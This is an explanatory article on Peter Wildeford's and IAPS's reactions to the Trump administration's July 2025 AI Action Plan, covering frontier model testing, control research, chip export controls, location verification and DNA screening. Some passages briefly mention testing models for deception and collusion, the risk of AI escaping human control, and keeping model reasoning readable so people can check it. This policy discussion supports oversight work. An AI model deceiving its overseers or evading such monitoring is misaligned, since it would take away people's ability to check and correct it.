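# Peter Wildeford on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan

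## The Action Plan and what Wildeford's institute had asked for

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term. Its 28 pages contain about a hundred recommendations to federal agencies, all meant to keep the United States ahead of other countries, particularly China, in artificial intelligence (AI). They range from power lines and building permits to testing AI models for dangerous abilities and policing chip sales abroad. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whose institute had sent the White House its own proposals four months earlier, welcomed much of the plan and criticised other parts.

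Wildeford spent five years as a data scientist and software engineer before he co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank. In July 2025 he was its Chief Advisory Executive. He is also a forecaster, and *Peter Wildeford*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, places him in the top 20 on the forecasting website Metaculus. He published his main essay on the plan in his Substack newsletter, The Power Law, which he described in *Peter Wildeford's Shortform* as offering "forecast-driven analysis about AI, national security, innovation, and emerging technology". He has since become Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks bipartisan support for policies that prepare the country for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* introduced him under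 that title in 2026.

### From an order in January to a plan in July

The plan goes back to Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 January 2025. An executive order is a binding instruction from the president to federal agencies. This one required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, by then revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It also gave three of Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

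Those advisers were the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. By July the posts belonged to Michael Kratsios, who also ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State. The plan lists all three as authors.

On 6 February OSTP (2025) asked companies, universities, state governments and anyone else interested to propose priority actions by 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the exercise, collected 10,068 replies in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, not counting duplicates and submissions that did not answer the question.

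Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* calls Dean Ball the plan's primary staff drafter, and the Federalist Society's *Dean W. Ball* (2025) lists him as a former Senior Policy Advisor for AI at OSTP. But in *America's AI Action Plan*, posted on launch day in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball named Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as the authors, though he described the plan's questions as ones that "we set about to answer". He said comments from other agencies had made the draft much stronger, and he called the public's replies essential.

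### Three pillars and about a hundred recommendations

The White House's page for *America's AI Action Plan* lists three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" is the longest, with 15 headings that range from deregulation and open-source models to AI in the Defense Department. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, on electricity, chip factories, skilled workers and cybersecurity, among other things. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven, on selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from rivals.

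The subjects that IAPS works on are spread across the plan's pillars. The innovation pillar includes research into how AI models work internally and how to control them. The infrastructure pillar covers high-security data centres and the response to AI incidents. The diplomacy pillar includes recommendations on biosecurity and on export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, here AI chips and the equipment that makes them. It also covers the evaluation of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, for national security risks. The plan assigns these evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

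Sources disagree on how many recommendations the plan contains. Wikipedia's article gives "more than 90", while the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of what agencies had done by August 2026, uses a total of 103. The difference most likely comes from the plan's layout, which puts an unnumbered list of "Recommended Policy Actions" under each heading. One bullet may contain two or three separate tasks, or give one task to several agencies, so the total depends on what a reader counts as one action. Counting a shared task once for each agency would give a total well above 103.

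### What a recommendation can do

The word "recommended" matters legally. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) point out in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, that the plan is not formally binding and requires nothing of agencies or companies. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the key proposals "are just that — proposals", limited to the tools that the federal government already has. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked a number of the recommendations in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), but expected the plan's value to depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

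An agency can act on a recommendation if it already has the money and the legal power. Ball wrote that the drafters had chosen steps that agencies could take within one to three years using existing funds and authorities. The president can also turn a recommendation into an order. If a step needs new money or powers, Congress has to pass a law.

On permitting, the plan only recommended wider use of "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole classes of project from full environmental review. An executive order issued the same day gave agencies ten days to report which of their existing exclusions could help get data centres built. However, all of Trump's AI orders apply only as far as Congress has provided the money, and each has a clause that prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce it.

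Trump signed three such orders on 23 July.

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. Agencies must speed up permits for these projects and open federal land to them, and the Commerce Department must start a financial support programme, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

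President Trump's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* explains that groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, models and applications, and federal lenders and diplomats help the chosen groups close deals abroad.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) applies only to AI that the government buys. Agencies may buy large language models, the AI behind chatbots, only if the developers have followed two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these principles must pay to have its model removed.

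None of these orders deals with biosecurity, frontier model testing or the enforcement of chip controls, so on launch day the parts of the plan closest to IAPS's work were only recommendations.

### What IAPS asked for in March 2025

IAPS submitted its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) on 14 March, a day before the deadline. IAPS's *Shaping America's AI Future* credits Wildeford as one of nine contributors, so the requests are the institute's and not his alone.

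IAPS made its case in the administration's terms. It started from Trump's goal of dominance and warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were only about six months behind the American leaders. It wrote that AI might eventually exceed human abilities in many fields that matter for defence, and that major breakthroughs were likely during Trump's term, though experts differed on the timing. The reply does not use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Most of the requests are written as instructions to a named agency, as are the plan's recommendations. IAPS asked for voluntary testing, with a single point of contact in government, rather than licences or compulsory tests for AI developers.

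The requests come under three goals.

**Trust in American AI.** IAPS wanted federal research agencies to fund work on the security and reliability of AI models, and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. The standards were to match the top two levels of the RAND Corporation's five-level scale, which were designed with the hackers of powerful states in mind. IAPS also asked the government to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or water, and to give AI companies classified briefings on threats.

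The institutional request under this goal was for an AI Center of Excellence inside NIST, which would test models together with their developers, write standards and advise other agencies. The government could get there by restructuring, moving or replacing the AI Safety Institute. IAPS did not mind which, as long as there was some "center of gravity" for the work. (The plan has "AI Centers of Excellence" too, but those are places where companies can try out AI products under relaxed rules.)

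**Denying chips to adversaries.** IAPS argued that export controls were working and that DeepSeek had succeeded because the rules written in 2022 were weak. It based its case for tighter controls on how AI companies use their computing power. IAPS cited an estimate that 60 to 80 per cent goes to running models for customers rather than developing new ones. Newer "reasoning" models need even more computing power to run because they work through a problem at length before answering. A country short of chips therefore has to choose between research and deployment. IAPS expected a shortage to limit deployment immediately and to slow research gradually over years.

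IAPS asked the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, to extend the controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China, and to equivalent chips. It proposed a joint task force against smuggling, rewards for whistleblowers funded by fines on violators, and reports from cloud companies on their sales to Chinese customers. It also asked NIST to commission a feasibility study of "delay-based location verification", which measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. IAPS thought such checks could even permit more exports, for example to the Middle East, because the seller could find out whether the chips had been moved to China.

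To help the government notice and respond to new capabilities, IAPS asked for tests that went beyond cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction to cover deception by AI models, collusion between them and the automation of AI research. It wanted the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration to build classified tests in their own fields. It also proposed a White House council that could bring experts together at short notice to deal with sudden threats. Part of its argument was that if the government built this capacity before it was needed, it could react quickly and would be less likely to regulate without cause.

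To show the urgency, IAPS wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that models due later in 2025 would probably be able to guide novices through biological and chemical attacks. This claim was somewhat stronger than those in the company documents IAPS cited in a footnote. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had seen a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards.

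### What IAPS said the plan took up

In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, published after the launch, IAPS listed which of its own priorities it found in the plan. The table pairs each with the nearest request in the March reply.

| Priority that IAPS found in the plan | Nearest request in the March reply |
|---|---|
| Stronger chip export controls, including a look at location verification | Feasibility study of location verification; anti-smuggling task force; controls on the H20 |
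| Research on AI security, secure design, and a centre for sharing information on threats | Federal research priorities; NIST security standards; a pilot scheme for sharing threat information |
| High-security data centres for defence and intelligence | Security standards for model weights; classified test environments |
| National security tests of frontier models, led by CAISI | A centre in NIST for testing models; classified tests by security agencies |
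| Planning for AI incidents and sharing of information on vulnerabilities | Updated federal databases of software flaws; the White House expert council |
| AI for the cyber defence of critical infrastructure | No direct counterpart |

The match is closest on model testing and location verification. It is looser elsewhere, partly because IAPS drew the list from its other research as well as from the reply. On data centres, for instance, IAPS referred to private conversations and a forthcoming report. The overlap does not prove that IAPS influenced the plan. CSET found that the plan took in ideas from many of the most prominent respondents, including tighter security for AI laboratories and data centres, so IAPS was not alone in asking for that.

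The list omits several of the March requests, including the whistleblower rewards, the reports from cloud companies and the new critical infrastructure sector. It also omits the H20 chip. Only days before the launch, the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

In the same announcement, Wildeford said IAPS was pleased that the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously", and he called the plan's security steps essential. But he described the plan as "just the beginning", said its success would depend on careful implementation, and promised that IAPS would hold the administration "to a high standard".

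## July 2025: the provisions Wildeford welcomed

Wildeford's main essay on the plan was *Does Trump's AI Action Plan have what it takes to win?* (2025), subtitled "Ten takes on the AI Action Plan". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described Wildeford's coverage in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, most likely meaning this essay, though he does not name it. According to Mowshowitz, Wildeford led with the news that Trump and Rubio were now officially calling AI a new industrial revolution. Wildeford also pointed out that Congress was paying more attention to AGI and even superintelligence, and that some members had raised the possibility of losing control of AI.

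Mowshowitz's summary doesn't include Wildeford's overall verdict or list the ten takes individually. IAPS published two shorter statements from the same week in which Wildeford explains, in his own words, some of what he approved of.

In a collection of staff reactions that IAPS published after the launch, Wildeford wrote that he was happy to see the administration call AI "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", a phrase from the plan's introduction. He was also excited that it wanted the American people to benefit. The plan never uses the term AGI, and the phrase does not commit the government to expecting it. As Mowshowitz observed, AI could amount to an industrial revolution even if nobody ever builds AGI.

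In a press quotation, Wildeford called the plan "just the beginning" and named three kinds of "essential steps" in it: securing AI systems, addressing national security concerns, and building the capacity of government and companies to adopt AI responsibly. He told IAPS's readers that success would require all three to keep working together.

These aims are broad, and neither statement praises a specific testing programme, research programme or permit rule. Most of the detailed praise that IAPS published came from Wildeford's colleagues. Praise for parts of a plan can be mistaken for praise of the whole. A little later, Mowshowitz worried in *The Week in AI Governance* that officials would treat applause for good proposals as agreement that the plan was sufficient.

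### Testing frontier models

The plan addresses "national security concerns" most clearly with a programme to test whether frontier models could help someone do serious harm. Testers might have a model attack a practice computer network to see how far it gets, or ask it for the troubleshooting advice a novice would need to make a weapon. They can then compare the result with what the novice could manage using textbooks and a search engine.

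Under the White House plan, CAISI leads these tests in partnership with the companies that build the models. Agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons work alongside it. Their involvement is useful because a company usually has no access to classified weapons data, so it cannot judge whether its model has come close to reproducing any.

CAISI would also examine foreign models for security flaws and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), and compare the abilities of American and rival systems. The plan also calls for CAISI and the security agencies to update their tests as necessary, since a task that no model can do one year may be easy for the next generation. Federal agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers, because CAISI would struggle to do this work without them.

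Bullock put this section first among his ten highlights because in it the administration recognises that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks. Two of Wildeford's colleagues, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien, counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan. They wrote in IAPS's collection that they found this exciting because the centre's survival had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier.

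The weak point is that the testing relies on "partnership" with developers. Mowshowitz, who called the section excellent, asked how the government would ensure that it tested models before release rather than after, and what it would do if it found a problem. The plan has no answer to either question. CAISI could warn a developer, but the plan gives it no power to hold a model back. Wildeford's institute, IAPS, had already accepted this limit when it asked for voluntary tests in March.

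### Research on understanding and controlling AI

A second group of provisions deals with why AI models behave as they do. Developers know in general how a large language model works, but often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer. The White House plan presents this as a practical problem for the armed forces, because an officer cannot safely rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

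The plan's remedy is a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for ambitious technology, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It covers three fields. Interpretability research traces what happens inside a model between question and answer. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within set limits even when it misbehaves. Robustness research makes models harder for attackers to fool with specially designed inputs.

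The same subjects are to get priority in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides what federal research agencies fund. Several agencies would also organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

This research fits Wildeford's remark that the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously" better than anything else in the plan does, though he did not mention the programme by name. O'Brien did mention it in IAPS's reactions. He welcomed it and wanted it to include problems that industry neglects, such as what happens when many AI agents interact.

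Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised that the plan included the section. But he noticed that it justifies the research on the grounds that reliable AI is useful, and never mentions the danger of AI escaping human control. The choice of justification may not matter much at first, because a method that reveals why a model gave a wrong answer could also reveal that it was deceiving its user. It could matter later, when DARPA chooses which projects to fund.

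### High-security data centres

If the government runs AI on its most secret information, a spy who gets into the data centre may be able to steal both the information and the model. The White House plan therefore calls for data centres that can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, would work with industry to write new technical standards for them. Agencies would then move more of their AI work into classified computing facilities.

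This falls under securing AI systems, one of Wildeford's three aims. In IAPS's collection, he made the economic argument that it would be a shame to invest enormous sums in AI only for China to steal or sabotage the results.

Bill Anderson-Samways, another IAPS researcher, set out what the government would need to do besides writing a standard, which is the easier part. In his view, DARPA should fund new research on the security of AI hardware and its supply chain, because existing protections may not stop a capable state. The Defense Department should vet and monitor the staff of the private firms that build the centres. Contractors should have to train and fine-tune military models in the secure centres, as well as run them there, since an attacker who tampers with a model during training does not need to break in later.

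The standards are for military and intelligence work, so they would not cover a company's own data centre, where it may keep an unreleased model more capable than anything on sale. Under the plan, agencies are to cooperate with leading developers to protect the companies' work from theft and other threats. Christopher Covino of IAPS thought this would need a federal programme for sharing threat information, specialists who attack a company's systems to find weaknesses, and faster declassification of relevant intelligence.

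### Sharing warnings and responding to incidents

Banks and electricity companies already have information sharing and analysis centres, where members report attacks so that others can prepare. The plan would create one for AI, the AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. Suppose attackers find a way to make an AI system at a water company ignore its safety instructions. The company would report the attack, and the centre would work out which other operators use similar systems and warn them before the attackers reach them. Homeland Security would also issue guidance on repairing such weaknesses, and federal agencies would pass on those they discover.

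In IAPS's reactions to the plan, O'Brien compared this kind of arrangement to a "nervous system" for AI threats. Covino drew a lesson from ordinary software, whose makers put features before security for years and left weaknesses that are now widespread. However, the centre's value depends on what companies choose to report, and they may prefer to keep embarrassing failures quiet.

Under the plan, NIST, including CAISI, would work with AI and cybersecurity companies to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, including the "fly-away kits" that a team carries to the site of an attack or failure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would revise its playbooks, the step-by-step procedures that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, so that an agency's security chief consults its chief AI officer and CAISI. This is sensible because the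 usual remedies may not work. Restoring a backup, for example, does little good if the fault is in the model itself.

Covino called these measures a strong start but thought they lacked high-level coordination. Because a serious AI incident could hit several industries at once, he proposed a group to coordinate the federal response, like the one that already exists for major cyberattacks. He also repeated IAPS's March proposal for a White House expert council. Mowshowitz also wanted the government to plan more ambitiously, for a much wider range of incidents.

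In his press statement, Wildeford praised the plan for building "government and private-sector capacity", which could describe both the sharing centre and the response teams. But he tied the phrase to the responsible adoption of AI, so he may have meant training and procurement as much as emergencies.

### Screening orders for DNA

IAPS did not include biosecurity in its list of the priorities that the plan took up, and Wildeford did not mention it in either of his statements through the institute. He and his co-authors warned about biological attacks in their March reply, which shows that the subject concerned them, but not that he approved of the plan's remedy of tighter checks on people who buy DNA.

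Biologists often order DNA by sending its sequence, a long string of letters, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. A person with enough skill could order the genetic material of a dangerous virus and rebuild the virus without obtaining a sample. AI that helps with the laboratory work could reduce the skill needed. Screening is meant to catch such an order before the company fills it.

First, software compares the requested sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code that help make a germ or toxin dangerous. It must also look for near matches, because a buyer could change a few letters and still get something dangerous. Dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes, so a specialist then examines the matches and clears the harmless ones.

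The company also confirms that the customer and their institution are real and, if the order contains a sequence of concern, asks why they need it. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason, but an unknown buyer who gives a private address probably does not.

The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that a buyer can try to get around both checks by ordering fragments from different companies and joining them. Each company sees only its own fragment, which may be too short or too ordinary to raise an alarm. The plan therefore has OSTP bring government and industry together to design a way for DNA companies to share data.

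How well this would work depends on what the companies share. The recommendation refers to finding fraudulent or malicious customers. If the companies shared a list of suspicious buyers, someone rejected by one could not simply order from another. But a buyer who passed every company's identity check would still get through unless the companies could also see that the fragments fit together. They would have to compare the fragments without revealing their customers' confidential designs to competitors.

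The compulsory part of the White House plan applies to buyers. Any institution that receives federal money for scientific research would have to use DNA companies and synthesis equipment that properly screen sequences and customers. The government would enforce the rule and no longer rely on institutions' assurances. The details belong in a federal screening framework, and the Center for Health Security expected the updated version on 1 August 2025 because of an earlier executive order.

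Under the rule, a company or private individual without federal research money could still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen customers. In practice, the rule would reach somewhat further than its wording suggests, because a supplier that wants to sell to American universities needs a screening system and can then easily apply it to every order. But a terrorist would look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and the rule gives suppliers without federally funded customers no such reason to screen.

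The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Public Comment Response to RFI*, sent to the White House before the plan came out, pointed out that companies in many countries make DNA to order. It urged the United States to lead international efforts on screening, partly so that careful American suppliers would not lose business to careless foreign ones. Mowshowitz judged the plan's biosecurity measures very helpful but nowhere near sufficient, which seems right because they make the easiest route harder but leave others open.

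### Permits and power

Wildeford also did not mention permits or the electricity grid in his two statements. In the IAPS collection, the praise for how the plan grappled with energy and infrastructure came from Jenny Marron, then IAPS's Director of Policy and Engagement. The permit and grid provisions are relevant to the industrial revolution that Wildeford was glad to see the administration acknowledge, because AI on that scale needs a great deal of electricity.

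Besides the exemptions from full environmental review, the plan would put more data centres and their power plants through FAST-41, a federal process in which agencies agree on a public timetable for all the permits a large project needs. It also suggests a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. A developer whose site includes wetlands could then rely on a general approval instead of applying for an individual one.

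Some of the sites would be on federal land. WilmerHale's *Top Takeaways* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the Energy Department had already identified 16 possible locations in April, continuing work that began under Biden. Builders could not use equipment from hostile countries in the supporting power and telecommunications systems.

The White House plan would first stop power stations from closing too early and get more electricity through existing lines. Large users could cut their consumption when supplies are tight. The plan would then speed up the connection of "dispatchable" sources, which can produce power on demand, and it favours advanced geothermal energy, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion. Power markets would pay more for reliability. Unlike most of the security provisions, these measures have no named lead agency.

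Quartz's *Trump's AI agenda splits between doable and impossible* explains why permits may not be the main obstacle. Data centres used more than 4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department projected that the share could reach 12 per cent by 2028. Yet a utility that ordered a gas turbine in mid-2025 would not receive it until 2029. If a project must wait four years for its turbine, getting a permit a year sooner does not bring power any earlier. Faster permits help most where the equipment is already available or the site already has a grid connection.

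Mowshowitz thought the grid section had too much about connecting existing supply and too little about building more. He called the absence of wind, solar and battery storage a glaring omission, though he recognised that the plan's writers could not change the administration's energy policy.

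## July 2025: what Wildeford criticised or found missing

When Wildeford announced his essay, he named four weaknesses in the plan: its China strategy, its preparation for AGI, its permitting reform and the speed of its execution.

### Selling chips to China

The plan describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". About a week before publishing it, the White House had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. Several commentaries noted the mismatch, including Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* and ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan*.

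Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and kept its performance within the 2023 export limits. It is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training new models, but good at running finished ones because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025. Axios (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and members of Congress in mid-July, and that the company then announced it could get export licences.

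Wildeford had already asked the government to restrict the H20 in the March reply he helped write. In launch week, the detailed criticism of the reversal came from Onni Aarne, a consultant on computing policy, in IAPS's collection of staff reactions. Aarne's main complaint was that the plan does not settle what China may buy. It sets no limit on how powerful an exported chip may be, and it leaves open what Nvidia may sell once its existing H20 stocks run out. Trump had also scrapped Biden's worldwide system for licensing AI chips, and Aarne could not tell whether the administration meant to replace it or keep making deals country by country, as it had with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He suspected that officials disagreed with each other.

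Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly made the administration's argument for selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which was that Chinese companies should depend on American technology. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite and retest much of that code, so switching gets more expensive with every year it spends on Nvidia hardware. If the company can no longer get the H20, it has to switch anyway, and Huawei gains a customer whose money and bug reports help it improve. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a 2026 article that takes the opposite view, also reports the supporters' argument that withholding the chips achieves little because they are at least a generation old.

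Aarne replied that the sales would mainly help Chinese AI companies win customers worldwide, and would do little to slow Huawei or its Chinese chipmaker, SMIC. He also noted that the plan focuses mostly on allies building on American technology, which is a different policy from getting China to do so. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply to an earlier opinion article, likened the controls to a speed bump and cited DeepSeek's founder, who had admitted that the controls were his company's biggest constraint.

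However, Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that Huawei gained most from the controls. The company used the protected market to expand research and production, and its executives have openly acknowledged that American policy helped.

Both accounts could be right, since a shortage can hold back Chinese AI developers this year and still build up a Chinese chip industry over ten years. The effect of selling H20s depends on whether Huawei can already sell every chip that SMIC makes. If it can, H20s add to China's total and take very little business from Huawei. If Huawei has chips to spare, American sales take orders away from it. The AI Action Plan does not address this question or indicate how the administration would decide the next case, so Wildeford's criticism of the China strategy holds on that point.

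### Smuggling, and how to find a missing chip

Wildeford's entry in the IAPS collection was about chip smuggling. He welcomed the plan's call for vigilance but pointed out, citing the Financial Times, that smugglers had moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China while officials were writing the plan. The shipments included the GB200, Nvidia's most advanced product at the time and far more powerful than the H20. If the chips cost $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy 25,000 of them. The collection's warning that someone might steal or sabotage America's AI investments came from his colleague Shaun Ee.

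He called this "one small part of a larger problem", which IAPS had documented in a report with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report found that smuggling was a key way for the Chinese government to get computing power. Wildeford wanted the administration to treat smuggling as "a full red alert".

On smuggling, Wildeford wanted urgency more than a different policy, because the plan does contain measures against it. Often, a company in a third country buys chips legally and then ships them to China. Once the chips leave the seller's warehouse, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office, has few ways to learn where they are. The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean*, lists the plan's remedies as location verification and more checks on how buyers in high-risk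 regions use their chips. The plan would also bring intelligence agencies into the search for smugglers.

Location verification can work by timing a signal, the method that IAPS had asked NIST to study. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Malaysia. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip has to sign its answer with a secret key in its hardware, so that no other machine can answer for it. The answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal covered at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

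In practice the chip must be closer than the calculation suggests, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and lose more time in network equipment. These delays can make a nearby chip look distant but never the reverse, so a slow answer is only a reason to ask questions or send an inspector. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so one in the Malaysian data centre would pass the test even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

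The plan asks agencies only to "explore" ways of verifying where chips are. Aarne, who had co-written an early report on the idea, thought this wording was understandable and still allowed agencies to act. For instance, the government could test the technique with Nvidia in countries where smuggling is likely, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could use the results to prove that the company's chips were not being moved elsewhere. Congress was considering a stronger version in Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act.

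Finding a missing chip helps little if nobody follows up, and Aarne warned that BIS would need the larger budget the president had requested from Congress. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quotes an anonymous aide to the House Foreign Affairs Committee who called the bureau's IT systems "a legitimate national security threat". A red alert would have required money and staff, which the plan could not provide.

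### A plan that does not mention AGI

The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, although Wildeford saw growing congressional interest in both. Congressional Democrats named AGI as a reason for "appropriate safety guardrails" in a statement attacking the plan, and Mowshowitz records that Wildeford was glad they used the term.

A House hearing on 25 June 2025 illustrates this interest, though Wildeford may not have had it in mind. According to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention, and he warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". His willingness to discuss machines that escape human control does not yet amount to preparation, and he treated them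 largely as a reason to beat China.

Mowshowitz answered the complaint about AGI by arguing that the people who wrote the plan were trying to prepare the country for it as best they could "without explaining that" they were doing so. Much of the text fits his reading, because it contains measures that a government expecting AGI within a few years would want. Besides the model tests and the research on control, the plan directs intelligence agencies to monitor foreign frontier AI projects. It also directs the Defense Department to sign agreements with cloud companies that guarantee it computing power in a national emergency. For workers, it sets up a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs and funds retraining for those who lose theirs.

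The plan also does not say who in government should be told if a company builds a system that can do most of its own research, or what should happen next. Oscar Delaney, a research assistant at IAPS, raised the related problem that the most advanced models may be ones that American companies use internally and have not released, yet the plan calls for little transparency from those companies. He suggested legal protection for employees who report imminent dangers, as in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act then before Congress. Wildeford did not make this point in his statements through the institute, though it would fit under his heading of AGI preparedness.

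Two other colleagues, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, objected to the plan's picture of a race with China. They thought the two countries might one day face a shared competitor, powerful AI systems outside anyone's control, and might have to agree on limits. One possible agreement would ensure that models continue to write out their reasoning in human language before they answer, as current models do, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. Wildeford did not repeat this proposal in either statement, and his warnings about chips fit the plan's competitive outlook much better than the proposal does.

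Some readers did not fault the plan for this silence. James Pethokoukis, writing for AEI (2025), a free-market think tank, credited the plan with being openly a competitiveness policy and not a guide to "a world of superintelligence". CSET found that the plan concentrates on near-term actions but did not think this was necessarily a weakness.

The choice of words still has practical effects. An official who reads that AI is an industrial revolution may conclude that the government has decades to adapt, as it did with steam and electricity, while one who reads that AI may soon outperform people at most intellectual work has reason to ask what must be ready by a certain year. Mowshowitz similarly argued that the plan's many frameworks, roadmaps and standards look inadequate to anyone who expects AGI in 2028. By October 2026 the White House was using the vocabulary it had avoided, in the name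 of its "Super Intelligence Force". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes the force as a joint effort with six frontier AI developers.

### Permits that only Congress can change

Wildeford's list includes permitting reform, even though faster permits are among the plan's most prominent promises and Trump signed an order on them the same day. The plan works almost entirely within existing law. Agencies cannot rewrite the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews, or shorten the time opponents have to challenge a permit in court. They also cannot overrule the states, which decide the routes of most power lines. A lasting reform would need legislation, and the plan does not propose a bill.

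Some of the recommendations are even more tentative than the rest. The plan tells agencies to "explore the need" for a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. It favours nuclear power, but much depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Trump had ordered to revise its rules. Mowshowitz noted that the commission had 18 months to do so, and that the new reactors would have to wait until it finished.

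These delays matter more because the projects are so large. Developers regularly request 500 megawatts or more for new AI data centres, according to Quartz, which is enough for hundreds of thousands of homes, and conventional grid expansion takes at least four years. Even a perfect permitting law would not shorten the wait for gas turbines, which limits how much blame the administration deserves for slow construction. But the long timelines also strengthen the case for starting on legislation now, because power lines take years to build and need permits first.

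### Who would carry it out, and how fast

Under Ball's timetable of one to three years, the slowest tasks would finish in July 2028, six months before the end of Trump's term. IAPS expected major AI breakthroughs within that term, so some of the safeguards could arrive after the systems they were meant for. The plan names a lead agency for many of its tasks but sets hardly any deadlines.

The administration had also been shrinking the agencies that would carry out the plan. ChinaTalk called the plan "totally functional" but wrote that it seemed to come from a parallel universe in which the same White House had not set up DOGE, Trump's programme of cuts to the federal government.

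Jenny Marron of IAPS connected the staff shortage to the lack of an executive order on the plan's security measures. An understaffed agency will carry out the president's orders first and may put off his recommendations. Marron asked whether security would get its own order. Her concern is close to Wildeford's worry about speed, and both stressed implementation, but the point about the missing order is hers. Later events partly supported her concern. In January 2026, the Wilson Center reports, Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities for a House committee: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. The White House's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, includes an order on AI "innovation and security" dated 2 June 2026, more than ten months after the plan.

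Another problem, Ee and O'Brien pointed out, is that no statute establishes CAISI. It exists at the Commerce Department's discretion, so a later secretary could close it or reassign its staff without asking Congress. That makes it harder to recruit leading researchers, who would be leaving well-paid jobs for an office with an uncertain future. Ee and O'Brien wanted Congress to fund CAISI adequately, and they noted that members had already proposed bills to put it into law. Wildeford did not raise its legal status in either of his IAPS statements.

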